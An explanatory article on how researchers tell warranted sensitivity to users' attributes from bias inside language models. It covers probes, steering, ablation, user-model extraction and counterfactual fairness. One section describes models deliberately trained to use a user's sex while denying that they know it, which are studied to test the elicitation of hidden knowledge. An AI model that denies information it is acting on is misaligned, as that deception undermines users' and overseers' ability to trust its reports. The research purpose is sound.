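# Telling warranted sensitivity to a person's attributes from bias inside AI models

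## Two questions behind a charge of bias inside a model

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, form internal representations of their users and of people mentioned in text. From a few lines of conversation, a model can infer that a user is a woman or a beginner at programming, and its answers can change accordingly. A sensible adviser would make some of these changes too, but others are discrimination. Researchers who study bias inside models try to tell the two apart, partly by examining the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

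Suppose a 30-year-old user tells a chatbot that she is a woman and asks how much iron she needs each day. She then asks how to reverse a linked list, a chain of records in a computer program in which each record stores the location of the next. Her sex should change the first answer but not the second. *Iron*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health's Office of Dietary Supplements, recommends 18 milligrams a day for women aged 19 to 50 and 8 for men of the same age, and notes that menstruating women lose more iron through bleeding. Reversing the list means making every record point to the one before it, whoever is asking.

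The two moments may look alike inside the model. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) constructed dialogues in which users state their sex, race and class, and could still read these facts from the models' internal numbers, with little loss, five or more turns later. A researcher who looked inside the model while it was writing the linked-list code would probably find the user's sex there, but this finding, though correct, would not be evidence of bias.

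A charge of bias inside a model combines a factual question and a normative one. The factual question is whether the model represents an attribute (any property of a person, stated or inferred) and conditions on it, meaning that its output depends on the attribute. The normative question is whether that dependence is acceptable. Experiments on the model can answer only the factual question, because the normative one also depends on what the task calls for and how people ought to treat one another.

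### Probes, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, has 24 layers, and each activation has 2,880 numbers.

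Such an activation is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Much of the research relies on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, so moving an activation in one direction would make it represent a female user, and moving it in another would make it represent a question about food. Two dimensions are enough to show how this works.

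A hypothetical model has activations with only two numbers. The first is 2 if the user is a woman and −2 if the user is a man. The second is 3 for a question about nutrition and −3 for one about programming. A later layer computes a gate by adding the two numbers, subtracting 4 and replacing any negative result with zero. When the user asks about iron, the model recommends 8 milligrams plus 10 times the gate.

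| User and request | Activation | Probe score | Gate | Gate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, iron | (2, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, iron | (−2, 3) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, linked list | (2, −3) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, linked list | (−2, −3) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

For the woman's iron question, the sum is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so she gets 18 milligrams. The man's sum is −3, so the gate stays at zero and he gets 8 milligrams. In the linked-list request, the gate is zero for both, so they receive the same code.

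A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read an attribute from activations. In its simplest form, it has a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *h*, and its score is the weighted sum *w·h*. Trained on the toy model, a probe for sex would learn the direction (1, 0), which reads only the first number. It scores 2 for the woman and −2 for the man in both requests, so it identifies the user's sex correctly even where sex has no effect on the output. This is a general problem with probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states in its review of the field that decodability alone does not establish that the model uses what the probe decodes.

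Researchers test whether a model uses an attribute by intervening on its activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activation and observe the output. Subtracting 4 times (1, 0) from the woman's iron activation changes it to (−2, 3), which closes the gate and lowers the recommendation from 18 milligrams to 8. The same subtraction in the linked-list request doesn't change the output. The toy model therefore uses sex in the iron request but not in the linked-list request, although the probe's reading is the same in both.

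Steering can also mislead. Adding 6 times (1, 0) to the woman's linked-list activation gives (8, −3), which opens the gate in the middle of an answer about code. No user's words would produce a first coordinate of 8. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, guard against this by comparing directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount. They also tested the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the direction that reads a concept best differs from the one that changes it best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering along a probe's direction may therefore have little effect even though the model relies on the concept.

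Ablation means removing something from a model to see what the model does without it. To ablate a direction *w* of length one, a researcher subtracts from the activation the part that lies along *w*: *h′ = h − (h·w)w*. The woman's activation changes from (2, 3) to (0, 3), so the gate closes and the model tells her 8 milligrams, which is 10 too few. The man's answer stays the same because it was already the model's default.

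The formula deletes one direction, but the model may also store the information elsewhere. In an example from Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, a model writes the user's sex twice, as (*y*, *y*), where *y* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. For a woman, ablating the first coordinate turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). A probe that relied on the first coordinate no longer works, but a new one can read the user's sex from the second without error. If the rest of the model uses only the second coordinate, its output does not change, and a careless researcher would conclude that the output never depended on the user's sex. Jiang ran ablations of this kind on small models that tracked properties such as bracket nesting depth, and newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case.

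### Bias as departure from a standard

Even a complete account of the toy model would not settle whether it is biased. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, and point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the figures they cite, women are 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on how jobs ought to be distributed, which the percentages cannot show.

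Standards can also conflict. Danks and London point out that when the law forbids using an attribute that carries statistical information, a system must either break the legal standard or depart from the statistical one. In the iron example, the sex-blind answer is wrong. A chatbot that told every adult under 51 to aim for 13 milligrams, the midpoint between the recommendations for women and men, would leave women 5 milligrams short and men 5 over.

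Philosophers disagree about whether the neutral use of "bias" is a separate sense of the word. Thomas Kelly, whose book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, distinguishes an innocuous sense, as in a biased coin, from a pejorative one, as in a biased referee. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense. Whoever is right, an accusation of bias conveys little unless the accuser names the standard, and researchers have often failed to do so. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found no apparent normative concern behind 32% of them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) repeats the complaint and states that a judgment of bias "presupposes a normative baseline".

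A model's statistics cannot supply that baseline. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, notes that nurses in America today are healthcare workers, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Anyone may use the first two facts to infer who is a nurse. But at a party it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the odds favoured it. Training on text rewards a model for learning all three regularities, without distinguishing the third from the other two.

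Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as they are now built. The example does not fully support that conclusion. In the toy model, the same representation of sex affects the output in the iron request but not in the other request. A model could therefore, in principle, represent acceptable and unacceptable associations in the same way and still act on only some of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do this.

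Resnik also offers a tentative formula for harmful bias, and it shows where the normative question enters. Let *r* be everything the model represents about an input, and *r′* the same representation without any information that it would be unacceptable to use. The formula compares the probabilities of the model's outputs *o* in the two cases:

*D*( *P*(*o* | *r*) ‖ *P*(*o* | *r′*) )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the forbidden information makes no difference. (Resnik uses the inverse of this quantity, which would make harmful bias greatest when the forbidden information changes nothing, so the divergence fits the idea better.) To compute the divergence, we must first decide what to leave out of *r′*, which omits sex in the linked list example but keeps it in the iron example.

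### Protected attributes and shortcuts

A protected attribute, such as sex or race, is one that law or an accepted moral rule bars from certain kinds of decision, even where it predicts well. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task calls for. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes image classifiers for pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays. The tokens differed between hospitals and had nothing to do with the disease. Relying on them is a fault because the classifier will fail wherever the tokens no longer correlate with the diagnosis, not because anyone's rights protect them.

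The same attribute can be a shortcut in one answer and good evidence in another, sometimes for the same person at different ages. Sex is partly a proxy for menstruation in the official iron recommendations, which are 8 milligrams for both women and men from age 51, and 27 milligrams in pregnancy. A chatbot that tells a 60-year-old woman to take 18 milligrams because she is a woman has learned a correlation but not the reason for it. Showing that an attribute is relevant to a question therefore doesn't show that the model gives it the right weight.

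### When the facts are already known

One experiment separates the two questions, although it was designed for another purpose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of drawing out knowledge that a model has but denies having. To create such models, the researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 first-person questions with answers that fitted a user of one sex, and also trained them to deny knowing the user's sex. The models learned to do both. On a separate set of two-choice questions whose correct answer depends on the user's sex, they did far better than the original model, which scored near chance.

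That settles the factual question. These models condition on sex because their makers trained them to. The training answers include the iron recommendation, which is 18 milligrams in the female version and 8 in the male. They also include answers about how long the user spends choosing an outfit for an important event. The female version says that she likely spends "a noticeable amount of time coordinating colors", and the male version says that he will take "just a few minutes". Cywiński and colleagues describe the user's sex as "always relevant" to the questions in this set. That description is harmless for their purpose, which was to plant a secret. As a judgment about what an adviser may infer from a person's sex, it is plainly wrong about the outfit, and measuring the models further would not reveal the mistake.

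Conversely, agreeing that a user's sex should not affect an answer about linked lists doesn't show whether it does in a given model. Asking the model can't replace an experiment, because these models answer that they don't know the user's sex even though it affects their output.

### The steps of the argument

The argument that developers should remove a pattern in a model's activations has six steps, and it can fail at any of them.

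1. The model represents the attribute. A successful probe is weaker evidence for this than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined well-known probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and found that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations did about as well.
2. The model uses the attribute in the task at hand. The toy model fails this step for the linked list and passes it for iron.
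3. The use is causally unfair: the answer would have been different had the person's attribute been different, and the influence runs along a route that nobody can justify. The iron answer passes the first half of that test and fails the second, because the influence runs through blood loss.
4. The attribute is irrelevant to the task. This needs a rule about relevance, which has to come from outside the model.
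5. The use does harm. Blodgett and colleagues separate harms of allocation, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from harms of representation, where it demeans a group or portrays it less favourably. Thirty of the papers they surveyed gave allocation as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure it.
6. Developers can remove the attribute without losing something that matters more. In the toy model, deleting sex everywhere costs the woman 10 milligrams of iron and improves nothing.

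A failure at one step does not always show that the model is unbiased. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, requested workplace documents with prompts that told the model to sign off with either a man's or a woman's name. A probe on a small Llama model identified the name's gender 72% of the time, well above chance, yet in tests of GPT-4 the name had virtually no effect on the drafts. A charge of bias based on the name would have failed at the second step. But when the requests used phrasing more common among women, with more hedges and more "we", the drafts were plainer and less formal.

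## Showing that a model represents and uses a person's attributes

Researchers have tested the first two steps of the argument, that models represent users' attributes and that they use them. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from identifying what earlier tests failed to rule out.

### The TalkTuner dashboard

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat interface with a side panel that shows what the model appears to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Researchers use the term "user model" for the set of inferences a language model has made about the person it is talking to. TalkTuner used Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open chatbot from Meta that is now several generations old.

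To train the probes, the team needed conversations labelled with facts about the user. No suitable collection was available, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations, each meant to reflect an assigned attribute of the user, such as gender. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text, and its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

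At the end of each conversation the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activation *h* at its last token, which has 5,120 numbers. A probe converted the activation into a probability:

*p = σ(w·h)*, where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))*

They called these reading probes. They also trained control probes on the activation at the end of the user's last message, with no sentence added, because that is where the model begins its answer.

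The steering test used 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with its activations in ten layers pushed towards one value of the attribute and once with them pushed towards a contrasting value. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the two values, and guessing would be right half the time.

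| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

For every attribute, the less accurate probe steered the model better. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's later finding that the best direction for reading a concept is rarely the best one for changing it.

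In one experiment, a chatbot asked about transport to Hawaii at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After researchers set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A chatbot might reasonably mention cheaper flights first to someone on a tight budget, but whether a direct flight exists does not depend on the passenger's income.

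These tests show that pushing activations along certain directions changes the answers, but not whether a real conversation with a poorer user would push them the same way. Chen, Wu and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen intermediate. In the toy model of the iron question, changing the user from a man to a woman raises the recommendation by 10 milligrams. If the first number of the activation is held at −2, its value for a man, the recommendation stays at 8 milligrams despite that change, so the whole effect passes through that number. Chen and colleagues found directions for the same four attributes in several open chatbots, and their mediation analysis suggested that these directions play a causal role in the responses. They call the analysis delicate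 because the cues are subtle and other variables interfere. For instance, conversations about pregnancy and car repair differ in topic as well as in what they imply about the user.

### What the words alone give away

In a lecture on TalkTuner, Viegas (2024), one of its makers, raised a more basic doubt about whether the probes detect attributes of users or only of their words. In Viegas's example, a user types "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The probe may have found a representation of a rich person, or only one of the word "Rolls-Royce", which appeared often in the training conversations labelled "upper class".

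Small edits to a message's wording change the output of such probes. The LessWrong post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages on subjects such as cooking and tech support, producing 520 pairs. Adding emoji had the largest effect on the gender probe, shifting the weighted sum *w·h* by 0.62 on average, enough to move a probe's output from 50% to about 65%. The model may infer gender from emoji, as people do, or the probe may have learned to detect emoji. The pairs don't distinguish between these explanations.

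Pranjal Garg turned the doubt into a measurement in *How High Is 0.6?*. The idea is to compare a probe's score with what simpler information already predicts. Let *T* be the label, *O* some restricted description of the input, such as counts of short word sequences, and *I* the full input. The floor is the share of the variation in *T* that the best possible predictor could explain from *O* alone:

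*ρ²(O) = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)*

Here *Var(T | O)* is the variation in the label that remains once we know *O*. The ceiling, *ρ²(I)*, is the same quantity for the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and it matters because a probe can only show that the model has worked something out, beyond the obvious cues, by scoring inside it. If the probe explains a share *R²* of the variation, the fraction of the headroom it recovers is

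*U = (R² − ρ²(O)) / (ρ²(I) − ρ²(O))*

For categorical labels, Garg uses accuracy instead of *R²* and sets the ceiling to 1. With a floor of 50%, a probe that is 94% accurate recovers 0.44/0.50, or 88%, of the headroom. With a floor of 92%, it recovers 0.02/0.08, or 25%. With a floor of 96%, the result is negative because a word counter would be more accurate than the probe.

Garg trained a classifier on short word sequences from the TalkTuner conversations, and it reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The accuracies of all four reading probes fall within the classifier's margins of error, and those of all four control probes fall below its scores. Chen and colleagues tested the gender probe on 480 conversations, so a gap of two percentage points is about ten conversations. The classifier did equally well with only the user's side of the conversation. Chen and colleagues took their probes' higher accuracy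 in later layers as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. That inference is weaker now that a classifier with no access to any layer performs as well.

These results don't rule out a user model. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so their wording predicts the label almost perfectly, and a probe has almost no room to do better. Other published probes have outperformed word classifiers. For example, some probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons was at chance. For user attributes, the word classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. Some of its earlier accuracy therefore depended on how one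 model writes, and a probe tested the same way would have more room to beat it. Garg's comparison also covers only reading attributes from the model, so it doesn't affect the steering results.

### Belief Self-Distillation

TalkTuner's labels record which user GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat was playing. But a model can be wrong about its user, and a wrong inference affects its answer as much as a right one. If a chatbot infers that a woman is a man and recommends 8 milligrams of iron, a probe that correctly outputs "woman" misses the inference that caused the error. Several researchers therefore try to read the model's "belief" about the user, meaning only the probabilities it gives to different values of the attribute.

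In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extract such beliefs using two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Both copies are frozen, meaning that training does not change their weights.

1. The researchers show the model a conversation followed by a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. They record the probabilities it gives to the options, *b*, averaging over several wordings and orders of the options because models tend to favour some letters.
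2. The teacher reads the conversation without the question. From its activation *h* at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers, a matrix *A* computes a user vector of only 128 numbers: *v = Ah*.
3. The student sees the question without the conversation. A second matrix, *B*, expands the user vector back to full size and adds it to the student's activation: *h′ = h + Bv*.
4. Training adjusts *A* and *B*, and nothing else, until the student's probabilities *b̂* are as close as possible to *b*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*( *b* ‖ *b̂* ).

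The student never receives the conversation, so anything it gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers. The training text included about 27,000 real conversations with chatbots and a similar number of adversarial prompts. The study covered 13 attributes, including gender, education, emotional state and trust in AI, in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They also tested the older approach, which trains probes on activations from ordinary requests preceded by a statement about the user. When they applied these probes to natural conversations, macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones) fell from 0.99 to 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.98 to about 0.40 on the other two models. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on Llama, so the activations from those conversations did contain information about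 the user's attributes.

The fall somewhat overstates the problem, because the definition of a right answer changed along with the text. In the artificial conversations the correct label is the stated attribute, while in the natural ones it is whatever the model answered when asked about the user. Still, a probe trained on conversations where users state their attributes works poorly on ordinary chat. The lasting traces of sex, race and class that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in constructed dialogues may have no equivalent in conversations where nobody mentions these attributes.

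Holmov and colleagues tested whether the user vector has any effect by changing it. To change male to female, they took the average user vector from conversations with apparently female users, subtracted the average from those with apparently male users, scaled the difference to length one and wrote it into the model through *B*. On Llama, this flipped 78% of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the attribute, compared with 21% for steering with the full activations and 13% for a random vector. The advantage over full activations was smaller on the other models, OLMo-3-7B (23 percentage points) and Qwen3-8B (13 points). On Qwen, a random vector alone flipped 27% of the answers.

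The edits were also imprecise. On Llama, changing one attribute flipped 37% of the model's beliefs about the other twelve, a larger share than steering with full activations flipped on the attribute it targeted. Some of this may be reasonable inference, since a user with a university degree is more likely to have a high income. But if an answer changes after an edit to "gender", a researcher can't be sure that gender caused the change.

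The 78% is also limited to answers to questions about the user, like those the researchers used in training. They give examples of the edits changing ordinary output, such as the sex of a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but they did not measure how often this happens. The result is therefore much better evidence that the vector holds the model's belief about the user than that this belief guides the model's advice.

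Many of these beliefs also depend little on the individual user. The vectors for actual conversations all point in nearly the same direction as the average user vector, which decodes, with low confidence, as a male, European, middle-income, apolitical user.

### Beliefs that show in the answers

A model's behaviour can also show what it has inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, published by the research group Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study what they call revealed beliefs. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone living in Japan. They collect such answers and have GPT-4.1-mini judge which attribute, if any, each one assumes. This measure comes closer to the second step of the argument than a multiple-choice question does, because an attribute that shows in an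 answer has already affected it.

They then trained a decoder to predict revealed beliefs from activations. The decoder is another copy of the model, fine-tuned to take in activations together with a plain-English question, such as which nationality the model attributes to the user. Its training examples came from prompts in which a hidden instruction described the user, for instance as a mother of two, and the user then asked a question to which the description was relevant. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's answer reflected the description, which left about 79,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the decoder only the activations from the user's question, so that it couldn't read the description directly.

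On PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants reported their own demographics, the decoder identified users' gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' true gender. The decoder is therefore more accurate about the gender the model assumes than about the user's actual gender, and an investigation of bias needs to detect the assumed gender. The decoder's advantage over asking was greater for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. There, the decoder identified users' gender 47% of the time, against 26% for asking the model an open question and 6% for asking in multiple-choice form.

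However, revealed beliefs are hard to collect from real conversations. When the researchers asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. The stories therefore reflected a storytelling habit rather than a belief about the user. Only two requests, for a Wikipedia-style biography box and for an obituary, worked well enough, and only for gender in the small 8B model, so the 73% figure applies only to that attribute and model.

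Choi and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could be used to control the model. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, such as "male" instead of "female", and then checked whether the model's behaviour had changed too. They compared a decoder that read a single middle layer with one that read all layers. Neither was clearly better at reading beliefs, so reading accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one, but they differed sharply in control. Adjustments made using the single-layer decoder changed its answer but had much less effect on the model's behaviour, while those made using the all-layer decoder changed both.

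As a further check, the team used a method that does not depend on the decoder to find 14 neurons (individual units within the layers) that led the 8B model to treat a user as French, and did the same for India and South Korea. Turning up the French neurons made the model more likely to write "France" in the user's biography box. The decoder's answers changed to match, although it had never been trained on such edits. Agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than either provides alone.

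### Readable, faithful and used

Even a model that represents people accurately may make little use of that representation. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separates three properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. A representation of groups is readable if a probe can recover information about a group from the model's activations, faithful if groups that differ more in reality are also further apart inside the model, and used if it influences the model's answers.

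The people here are survey respondents described in a prompt, not users. Robbani took 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, from a large panel survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center. For every two groups *i* and *j* of the same type, one distance measures how differently they answered the survey, and another measures how far apart their activations lie in Mistral-7B, an open model. Faithfulness is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

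*ρ = Spearman( D_survey(i, j), D_model(i, j) )*

Suppose the survey distances are 0.1 between groups A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. If the corresponding distances in the model are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the order is the same and the rank correlation is 1. If they are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, the rank correlation is −1, although a probe might still tell the three groups apart without error. Robbani compares an accurate probe to a phone book, whose entries can all be right without forming a map.

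The best maps were in attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and the best of that many will look good partly by luck, so Robbani chose heads on some of the data and scored them on the rest. The correlation reached 0.63 both for groups defined by age and party and for groups defined by education and income. For groups defined by race and religion, it was between 0.21 and 0.32 and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

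The model's predicted answers, by contrast, hardly depended on who the respondent was. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved them by about 0.004, while the model's total error on the same scale was about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7 points. The task was to predict how a particular group would answer, so the fault here is that the model conditioned too little on the attribute.

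Robbani copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another and checked whether the prediction moved towards the first group's real answers. The only effect that survived correction for the number of tests was for race combined with political ideology, which had one of the least faithful maps. Education and income had one of the most faithful maps, but copying activations in any single layer had no detectable effect. These causal tests cover one model, with twelve pairs of groups for each type, and they would miss information that the model stores in several layers at once. There is good evidence that the attributes a model maps most faithfully aren't always the ones it uses, but too little to show how often this happens.

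Robbani's last test shows that a probe can predict survey answers better than the model does while recovering little about how groups differ. The probe's predictions from the activations were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But a predictor that ignored the group and averaged the other groups' real answers to the same question was much closer still. The probe had mostly learned how Americans in general answer each question, and recovered almost nothing about which groups agree with a statement more than others.

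### Real users and current models

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a person's attributes by changing who the user appears to be while keeping the question the same, which doesn't require looking inside the model. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which includes the user's email address in the model's input. They presented users to Claude models under the identities of 280 people and asked questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's identity, such as how likely the model was to solve a hard exam problem. Claude Sonnet 5 estimated its chances 1.5 percentage points lower on average for users who appeared to be well-known figures in AI than for ordinary users.

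That effect is small on average, but it is larger for some people. After saying how it would act, the model stated its confidence that it would do so. This confidence fell by 1.4 points for famous AI figures as a group and by 5.0 for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of them. In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to find out whether it has conditioned on the user's identity.

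Few users are famous, and most don't state their age or ethnicity. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, took about 34,500 ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, including those in PRISM, and added questions such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. The participants had reported their demographics, so the researchers could compare the advice that three open models would have given to different groups.

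Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but all were small. Among the significant differences in recommended salary, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed. But individual conversations could change a recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

The models also showed little sign of inferring the users' attributes. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was asked to guess seven attributes from the PRISM conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two of the smaller models did only slightly better than chance, far below the 94% to 98% that the TalkTuner probes scored. This gap supports the suspicion that the TalkTuner scores reflected how the TalkTuner conversations were written.

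The conversation's topic predicted the models' advice better than the user's demographics did. The models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgeting or job hunting. The figures below give the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended for two users.

| | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
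| Different demographic group | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic differ by almost $1,500. Discussing different topics adds about $180 to that difference, and being from different groups adds between $3 and $14. Most of the variation therefore comes from something that neither variable captures, although PRISM's topic labels are coarse, with only 22 clusters, and finer ones might explain more.

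Neplenbroek and colleagues call topics proxies for demographic groups because the two are correlated. Younger people in PRISM, for example, talked about job hunting more often and received slightly lower salary recommendations. The model can produce this difference without inferring anyone's age. But topics account for only part of the group differences. Adding them to the statistical model reduced the small influence of demographics by about 14%.

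This distinction affects how a developer could change the advice. If a model lowers its salary recommendation because it has inferred that the user is young, a developer could try to remove that inference. But if the model lowers it because the user has been talking about job applications, removing all information about age from the activations might not change the advice. The researchers tried the simplest remedy, an instruction not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, and it worked only for the political questions.

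## Counterfactual fairness and its limits

A model can use a person's attribute without treating anyone unfairly. One test of fairness is whether the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues turned this test into a mathematical definition that many later researchers have used or adapted.

### The definition and its three steps

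The definition needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person comes about. Let *A* be the protected attribute and *X* the other facts we observe, such as a test score. *U* stands for background factors that we don't observe and that neither *A* nor *X* influences, such as aptitude. The prediction or decision is *Ŷ*, and *Ŷ(a′, U)* is the prediction that a person with background *U* would receive if we set their attribute to *a′*. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all observed facts *x* and attributes *a*, every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a′*,

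*P( Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a )*

In words, the chance of each prediction for a given person stays the same when we change their attribute and everything it causes. Both sides of the equation describe the same actual person, because the conditions after the bar are identical. The right-hand side takes three steps to compute.

1. Infer the person's background factors from what we observe about them.
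2. Change the attribute, leaving the background factors alone.
3. Recompute whatever the attribute influences, and then the prediction.

Suppose a test underrates members of one group by 5 points. The score is *X = U − 5A*, where *U* is aptitude and *A* is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If a member scores 65, we first infer an aptitude of 70, then change *A* from 1 to 0, and finally recompute the score, which becomes 70.

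If a university uses the raw score as its prediction of aptitude, it predicts 65 for the actual member and 70 for the same person outside the group, so its predictor fails counterfactual fairness. If the university adds 5 points for members, it predicts 70 in both cases (65 + 5 and 70 + 0), and the predictor passes. When the distorted score is the university's only measure of aptitude, a fair predictor must therefore use group membership.

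Kusner and colleagues prove a version of this result for car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though it never uses race. A standard linear regression that includes both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because it subtracts the part of the preference for red that comes from race.

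The same holds for what a researcher might find inside a neural network. Suppose a network has an activation of two numbers, the score and the group, which for our member is (65, 1). It makes the fair prediction of aptitude by adding the score to 5 times the group number. A probe would find group membership in the activation, and steering would confirm that the network uses it. But if a developer ablated the group number, the member's prediction would fall from 70 to 65, and the fair predictor would become the unfair one.

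### What a fair prediction costs

Kusner and colleagues also tried the definition on records of 21,790 American law students, from which they predicted first-year grades. They first estimated each student's earlier grades and entrance exam score from race and sex alone. They then predicted first-year grades using only how far each student's actual results were above or below those estimates. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The researchers believed that race and sex had biased the first-year grades too, in which case a model that meets the definition has to lose some accuracy in predicting them.

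Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed the definition, returns to this problem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. A bank may give a business owner a fair score, but if local customers avoid the business because of the owner's ethnicity, it is still more likely to fail. The owner may end up in debt, and it isn't clear that the loan has helped them. Silva argues that governments or charities should help cover the cost of failure, so that lenders don't have to refuse people whom others treat unfairly. That may be good policy, but it gives little guidance to a bank that has to decide before such help exists.

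The definition also leaves open which attributes to protect, a choice Kusner and colleagues treat as given. If we protected sex in the iron example, the correct answer would not meet the definition, because the model would have told the same woman 8 milligrams had she been a man. We would have to decide beforehand that sex needs no protection there, or use a later version of the definition that allows an attribute to affect the answer through some causal paths but not others.

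### The dispute over demographic parity

Causal models are hard to justify, so a purely statistical check would be convenient. Demographic parity is the best-known candidate. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

*P( Ŷ = y | A = a ) = P( Ŷ = y | A = a′ )*

Anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check demographic parity. In the test-score example, if aptitude is distributed the same way inside and outside group A, adding 5 points to members' scores achieves both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two requirements nearly always coincide.

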